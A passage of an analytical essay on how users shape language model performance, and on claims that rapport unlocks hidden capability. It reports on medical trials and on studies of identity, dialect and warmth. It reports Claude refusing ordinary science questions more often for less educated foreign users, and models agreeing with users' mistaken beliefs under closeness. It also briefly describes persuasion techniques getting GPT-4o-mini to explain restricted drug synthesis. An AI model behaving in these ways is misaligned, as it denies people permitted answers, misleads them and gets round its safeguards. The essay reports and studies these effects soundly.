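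The comparison also depends on what the control group already has. On one long task in the computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the key research paper. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, not a significant difference.

Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants may have needed more prompting expertise than four hours of training gave them, but they couldn't test this directly. On the one task they analysed for it, people who used the models more heavily or uploaded more images weren't significantly more likely to succeed, though heavy use doesn't necessarily mean skilled use. In the computer-based study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some of the loss in performance there probably came from novices not adopting the models' answers.

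### What simulated patients leave out

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their ten scenarios, telling GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to consult each of the three models before answering the same two questions.

In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one. Their success on a scenario only weakly predicted how often real people chose the right service, and didn't predict how often real people named a relevant condition.

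Like the simulated users in the tests of clarifying questions, these patients had all the information in their prompts, and they couldn't forget a symptom or feel embarrassed about it. They also made the final choice, and a model that would do well in a medical exam is likely to recognise a good suggestion even when told to act as if it knows nothing about medicine. The simulation therefore made it too easy to get information by asking the patients, and too easy for the patients to adopt a good suggestion.

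Researchers can build some human failings into a simulation. Laban and colleagues had their simulated user reveal a request one piece at a time, which greatly lowered performance. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases. With ordinary simulated patients, each model's accuracy stayed within 6 points of its score on the written exam, but it fell markedly when the researchers gave the patients human-like cognitive biases. This shows that a distorted account can mislead the models, but not how often real patients give one, because the researchers chose the biases.

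Exam questions are also a poor substitute for testing with users. Bean and colleagues tested their three models on 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

### Newer models and longer use

Bean and colleagues ran their experiment between August and October 2024, using models that are now far out of date. They paid participants £2.25 each to discuss an illness they didn't have. A newer model might ask better questions, and someone who is actually ill, or who has used a chatbot for years, might give better answers. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

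More recent trials show that access to a model can help a great deal, so the lack of improvement in the first American trial isn't a general rule. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, nearly all of whom had used language models before, 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4% without. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* randomly assigned 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands to work with or without GPT-4o, and those with access did significantly better.

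A better model doesn't automatically close the gap between its own score and its users' scores. GPT-5 was much newer than the models in the public trial, and doctors who saw its suggestions still scored 20 points below it. Brief use doesn't fully explain the gap either. Over eight weeks in the laboratory, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. On the computer-based problems, however, novices' scores with models did rise over time on most of the tests.

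None of these trials tested members of the public with a current model. A model that interviewed patients as a doctor does could reduce the performance lost because of how users ask questions, but users would still have to decide whether to follow its advice.

Another approach is to remove the need for a prompt. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work during a visit and warns them only when it detects a possible mistake. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. OpenAI co-wrote the study with the company that runs the clinics, so both have an interest in the result. The tool's users were trained clinicians, who can tell better than most patients whether a warning is right.

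## The claim that the right user unlocks a model's full capability

In most of these trials, people got less out of a model than it could do alone. Some people who spend a lot of time with language models believe they get more. They say that respect, trust or affection, built up over long conversations, brings out work that users who treat the model as a tool never see. If they are right, ordinary benchmarks underestimate what models can do, because researchers run them without first building that kind of relationship with the model.

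### What the advocates report

The fullest first-hand case for this claim is *human ai relationality is already here*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Its author says that people who patiently build "complex and emotionally resonant" contexts get better outputs, and that treating a model purely as a tool may limit its performance. The essay quotes Janus, a writer known for exploring models at length, who advises users to "love it and treat it with respect", saying this will guide their own actions.

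The essay's main example is a conversation with GPT-4o about a "stuck" feeling that another writer, Holly Elmore, had described in her own essay. Elmore saw screenshots and replied that the model had "utterly nailed it". When someone asked for the prompt, the author gave none, saying that this kind of engagement "cannot be reduced to a replicable prompt". The author also admits having few measurements.

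Plastic Labs' *On Intellectual Respect* (2024) similarly argues that people no longer give language models and their latent abilities enough intellectual respect, and that treating models with respect and trust may lead to something close to independent agency. Plastic Labs sells software that models users' identities. Reitz writes in *The Rapport Paradox* that rapport "measurably improves" a model's output, but reports no measurements. Microsoft tells users that courtesy improves its assistant's performance, but also gives no data.

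The advocates have some good reasons. A model learns to predict what particular people write, so it picks up clues about who is writing. According to the LessWrong essay, Claude recognised a native French speaker from the way an English sentence was constructed. A model that can do this may also notice when a user is careful and well informed. Finn's *You should be nicer to your LLMs* adds the familiar argument that a respectful prompt resembles the start of a good exchange, such as one in which a well-explained change to a software project gets a careful review.

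Long conversations also change how a model behaves, because every earlier turn is part of the prompt. For example, conversations that ask a model to reflect on its own workings can make it act less like its usual assistant character. This change isn't necessarily an improvement. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, spreading a request over many turns made models perform considerably worse.

Reitz may have the best explanation, which is that rapport improves the user. People who think of the model as a partner provide more background, ask better questions and object when something is wrong. He also warns that rapport misleads them about what the model is.

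Tariq Ali and a co-author suggest, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that models may have learned from human text to reciprocate good treatment. They compare this to employees doing better work when morale is high. They also give reasons for doubt, including that training a model to achieve results could remove such habits. Most of their evidence is about what a model is willing to do. In one experiment they cite, human persuasion techniques got GPT-4o-mini to insult the user and explain how to make restricted drugs. The model usually withholds such responses, but anyone could have typed the prompts that produced them.

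### Three predictions

In its loosest form, the claim can't fail. If a sceptic is friendly to a model and gets nothing special, an advocate can always reply that the friendliness wasn't sincere. A version that an experiment could refute would make these predictions:

1. Users with rapport get better results than comparable users on tasks that someone else chose, when the graders don't know whose work they are reading.
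2. The advantage remains when both groups give the model the same information and take the same number of turns.
3. The advantage belongs to the user, so a stranger who copies the text doesn't get it.

The first prediction could be true just because people who build rapport know more about their subjects or put in more effort. The second isolates the effect of the relationship itself. Since a model receives only tokens, the third could be true only if the harness added something to the user's session that the stranger's lacked, such as stored memories of the user.

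A user's name can also matter. In JenniferRM's *fable asks for and gets some hospitality*, a model tells a long-standing LessWrong commenter that her name seems familiar and describes her interests. A famous or prolific writer may therefore get different answers than a stranger would. But the model receives the name as text, so a stranger could type it too.

Some advocates already treat rapport as something that can be copied. *Collaborating with Humans on Research Code* describes a researcher, Clément, whose standing instruction file for Claude includes the line "You're not a tool, Claude, you're a collaborator that I value and respect." Anyone else who uses the file will get any benefit that line provides.

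No published experiment appears to have tested these predictions by comparing users who claim rapport with users who don't. The nearest experiments test parts of the claim, such as whether it matters who the user seems to be, how they write, or whether they sound close to the model.

### Who the user seems to be

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested models on multiple-choice questions preceded by short biographies. Of the questions, 1,000 came from SciQ, a set of science questions, and 817 came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In one experiment, the biographies differed in education and country but had the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. The table shows the share of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

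| Biography before the question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude scored 26 points lower on the same science questions when the biography described the less educated Iranian than when there was no biography. Refusals caused some of the drop in these experiments. Across all of them, Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It declined to tell a Russian villager which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but answered "nuclear" when there was no biography.

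So the user's apparent identity can affect whether a model gives an answer it is capable of giving. There is much weaker evidence that a favourable identity raises performance, which is what advocates of rapport need to show. No biography in the table raised a score by even a tenth of a point, though on TruthfulQA, Claude's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.2% with the biography of a male doctoral student from China. It fell to 72.3% with a similar biography of a female doctoral student from Iran. Both had strong credentials, so expertise alone doesn't explain the difference.

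Llama's score fell by 21 points when it was given the biography of the educated American in the table, but rose slightly when Poole-Dayan and colleagues used biographies based on those of real doctoral students. At least for this small model, the particular text seems to have mattered more than the kind of person it described. Some of the other tests used caricatures as their less educated biographies, with lines such as "book learning not my strong", so they may exaggerate what happens to real users.

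People usually reveal their background through how they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested the effect of dialect separately from that of a stated identity, using two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models completed sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion or politics. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, the models refused more often and their answers were further from the original text. When the request was in African American or Singaporean English and stated no identity, the models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the original than with standard English. Those answers were also more negative about sensitive subjects.

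Certain ways of writing can therefore get answers that others don't, even without any relationship between the user and the model. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with a language model's help, and the same few words worked on thousands of requests.

### How patients write

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine changes to patients' messages that were meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. These included swapping the patient's gender, adding typing errors or blank space, and making the language more anxious or more dramatic. They asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician or have a test.

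In a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, all nine changes to patients' messages altered the models' advice about managing at home. Dramatic or "colorful" language had the largest effect, increasing the rate of changed recommendations by about 13 percentage points, while extra blank space increased it by about 6. The changes mostly led the models to recommend less care, including for patients who needed it. No doctors read the altered messages, so some of the changes might also have affected how a doctor would judge the case.

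A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), addressed that problem. Ten doctors judged original and altered messages, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority verdict on the original messages 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than an individual doctor did (90.5%). Dramatic language lowered its accuracy by 10 points. Even on cases where the doctors' majority gave the same recommendation for both versions, the models lost accuracy, averaged over four kinds of change.

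| Who judged the case | Change in accuracy when the message was altered |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 points |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 points |

In the follow-up, altered messages often made the models recommend more unnecessary care, whereas in the earlier study they mostly led to less care. The results may differ because the studies used different models and scored the advice differently. But the studies offer little guidance on how to address a medical chatbot, since the same kind of language can lead it to recommend either more care or less.

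It isn't known whether these effects persist in models released in 2026. Studies published this year still find them, but *Sense and Sensitivity* and *Dialect vs Demographics* tested models from 2024 and 2025. Developers could have reduced the problem since then, and current models would be easy to test.

Some evidence also comes from real users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), people in the United States completed tasks with an AI agent, and success differed between speakers of standard American English and speakers of African American English. The gap remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. This is an effect of the user, but the study doesn't show how much of it came from the agent's response to dialect and how much from what people asked for or when they gave up.

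### Closeness and agreement

Rapport can make a model more likely to agree with the user, which is a problem when the user is wrong. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) comes unusually close to testing the advocates' claim. Some of its questions came with a message expressing anger or a close relationship, and some also stated the user's belief about the answer. The table shows the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model before any training in warmth.

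| Message added to the question | No belief stated | User's belief stated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 71.8% |
| Anger | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| Closeness | 78.9% | 67.5% |

When the user stated no belief, closeness raised accuracy by less than half a point. When the user stated a belief, accuracy was more than 4 points lower with closeness than without it, and nearly 6 points lower than when the user was angry. A version of the model fine-tuned to be warmer scored only 60.2% with both closeness and a stated belief.

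These results come from one older model, and a line or two of affection is a poor proxy for months of conversation. But the results suggest how rapport could feel helpful while doing harm. Someone who confides in a model usually tells it what they think, and a model that agrees with them will seem perceptive.

Many products now store information about the user and add it to later prompts. This can help when the information is relevant, but *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding an irrelevant user profile lowered accuracy on mathematics, commonsense and general-knowledge questions by up to 4.3%. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less affected by the profile.

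Stored information about a user can also affect answers without making them obviously wrong. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models remembered facts about a user, such as age, occupation or disability, and asked questions with no single right answer. These facts changed the models' reasoning more than meaningless additions to the prompt did, even when the final answers were fluent and plausible. On questions with a right answer, *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalised models often repeat what the user said earlier instead of giving the facts. A long-standing user may therefore get different answers from a stranger, but not necessarily better ones.

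### Kind words to a struggling model

Santana and Vico (2026) came closest to testing kindness directly, in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, 50 tasks that required a command tool, and broke the tool so that every command failed. Once the model had tried at least five times and its output had become more erratic, the software sent it one of several messages. The kind message told the model that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop or try something else.

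| Message | Average attempts | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 8% |
| Technical notice | 33.4 | 8% |
| Technical advice, written as "I notice..." | 32.7 | 12% |
| Kind message, written as a system notice | 31.0 | 14% |
| Kind message, written as "I can see..." | 26.7 | 36% |
| The words of that message in random order | 33.3 | 8% |

Only the kind message in the first person made a large difference. The scrambled version with the same words had no effect, so the model was responding to more than the presence of words like "fine" and "stop". Using internal measurements borrowed from Anthropic's emotion research, Santana and Vico found less "desperate" activity after the kind message than after the technical notice, but also less "hopeful" and more "resigned" activity.

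This is good evidence that sympathetic wording can change how a small model behaves when it is stuck. It doesn't show whether the wording improves performance, because the tool never worked and no message could have led to success. Giving up on a broken tool is sensible, but the wording would hurt performance if it also made the model give up more easily on hard problems that have a solution. The sympathetic message also explicitly gave permission to stop, although the impersonal version did too and had much less effect.

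The experiment also counts against the idea that the benefit depends on a particular person. The model had no history with the sender, and a program inserted the same message each time. If the sentence is useful, a harness could send it automatically.

### Why sincere reports can mislead

An advocate of this claim can describe every conversation honestly and still be wrong about what caused the good ones. People choose their topics and tend to be friendlier when a topic interests them. Suppose a model gives a striking answer to 30% of open-ended questions and 10% of routine chores, whatever the user's tone. A user has 100 conversations of each kind and is friendly in most of the open-ended ones and curt in most of the chores. This user should expect a higher rate of striking answers in the friendly conversations, even though tone has no effect.

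| Tone | Open-ended questions | Chores | Striking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 80 | 20 | 24 + 2 = 26 |
| Curt | 20 | 80 | 6 + 8 = 14 |

Warm conversations contain nearly twice as many striking answers as curt ones, even though tone has no effect. The user would have to vary the tone at random within each kind of task to discover that it has no effect.

The LessWrong essay lists several correct guesses that Claude made about its users but gives no count of the wrong ones. Readers are also more likely to see screenshots of impressive replies, since few people post ordinary ones.

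Elmore's reaction to GPT-4o's interpretation is some evidence of its quality, because she wrote the essay being interpreted. But she knew where the interpretation came from and had no interpretation from a plain prompt to compare it with. The user had also told the model how the same feeling turned up in their own life, which a plain prompt would not have included. The user is usually an even less reliable judge than an outsider, because the model writes its reply to fit what the user has just said.

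Expectations can also affect how people rate a model. A 2023 study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, cited in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), found that what people read about an AI system beforehand changes how trustworthy they think it is. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues tested whether such effects persist when people actually use a model. They gave each of 162 people one of six models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and described it either accurately or as a stronger or weaker model. Everyone then used it to recreate a picture, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

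Before they started, people who had been promised a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close. Opinions of the model tended to improve more when it met people's expectations (standardised effects of 0.47 and 0.50 on two scales) and when they became more confident working with it (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of their finished work didn't predict the change in opinion (−0.01 and 0.11, neither significant). So someone who comes away feeling capable and pleasantly surprised will probably praise the model whether or not the work improved.

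The same experiment offers some evidence on whether it helps to treat a model as a partner. In the acronym task, people who expected a weak model wrote longer and more collaborative messages, while those who expected a strong one gave more orders. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually had, with no detectable effect from what they had been told about it. The estimated effect of the description was 0.14 standard deviations for each step from undersold to accurate to oversold (p = 0.276). That implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.39, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. The scoring was also imprecise. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with people's, though about as well as people agreed with one another.

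A feeling of closeness is weak evidence too. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a model with each session, and the feeling grew about as fast with an ordinary model as with one that remembered them. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reports that users felt more rapport with an agent when it was given a persona that shared their concerns. Its reported results are users' ratings of the bond and the experience, which show that rapport can be produced on purpose but not that anyone got better work as a result.

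Finally, a model's own account of its abilities can't settle the matter. The LessWrong essay quotes a reply from Microsoft Copilot that it could engage more collaboratively with users who showed a clear grasp of its nature. The essay's author already held that view during the conversation. A model that continues text will often produce replies that fit the user's ideas, so this reply would be likely whether or not any hidden ability existed.

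### A test that could settle it

The existing experiments do not rule out an effect that appears only after long, sincere engagement. Testing for it would take a few months and require no new technology.

To test this claim, researchers would recruit people who say they have rapport with a particular model, and a comparison group who have used it for as long without making that claim. They would match the groups on how well they do similar work without a model. Everyone would use the same model version, harness and effort setting. The people claiming rapport would help choose the kinds of task in advance, so that nobody could object later that the test had missed their strengths. They could also talk to the model for as long as they liked before the test.

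People outside both groups would write the tasks. Some would be questions with known answers. Others might resemble the advocates' best examples, such as explaining a little-known essay to its author. The essay's author would score the explanations blind, in shuffled order and with names and greetings removed.

Each advocate would do half the tasks in their usual way and half with plain messages containing only facts and instructions, assigned by coin toss. Comparing a person with themselves removes differences in intelligence and subject knowledge. It doesn't fully separate warmth from effort, because people may write less helpful messages when they have to be plain, but the transcripts can help show whether they did.

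Strangers would replay the transcripts in fresh sessions, as in the earlier replay experiments with image generators. Conversations are harder to replay than single prompts because a later message such as "yes, the second one" may make no sense if the model's first reply changes. The strangers should therefore paste in the whole exchange, including the model's original replies, and have the model regenerate only the final answer. Repeating this 20 times per transcript would average out most of the luck.

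A second replay would use an edited transcript. Editors would replace the affectionate passages with neutral conversation of the same length, while keeping every fact, instruction and correction. Let L be the advocates' average score in their live sessions, R the score when strangers replay the full text, N the score with the neutral version, and C the comparison group's score. Then

L − C = (L − R) + (R − N) + (N − C)

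The first bracket is the effect of anything tied to the user that isn't in the text. The second is the effect of the affectionate language. The third covers information, instructions, corrections, extra turns and any remaining differences between the groups. The table uses invented results to show how the same 10-point advantage could have different explanations.

| Score | If the advantage is ordinary prompting skill | If affectionate wording helps | If something outside the text helps |
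|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates, live (L) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Full text replayed by strangers (R) | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Neutral version replayed (N) | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Comparison group, live (C) | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Results like those in the last column would be astonishing if the replays had included everything the model received. The first check would be whether the live sessions used stored memories or an account name that the replays lacked.

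An advocate could fairly object that a successful replay doesn't make the person unnecessary, because replaying a conversation doesn't give someone the skill to write prompts for a new task. To test this, strangers would continue from an advocate's opening conversation with a new task, and others would do the same task after a neutral conversation of equal length. If the advocate's opening improved the strangers' results, rapport would be a kind of text that people could share. If it didn't, but advocates still did better on new tasks, their advantage would come from knowing what to write next, which would be a real user effect and perhaps a teachable one.

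If 30 advocates did ten tasks each way and succeeded about half the time, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the test would be likely to detect only a difference of 11 points or more. With 120 advocates, it could detect a difference of about 6 points. The advocates say the difference is obvious to them in daily use, so a test of this size should find it.

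Some people will still object that sincere rapport can't survive an experiment, so researchers could use real conversations instead of staged ones. They could ask advocates to save all their conversations for a month, choose some at random rather than let the advocates pick the best, and replay those with and without the affectionate passages. This would require only the advocates' permission, careful editing, blind graders and computer time.
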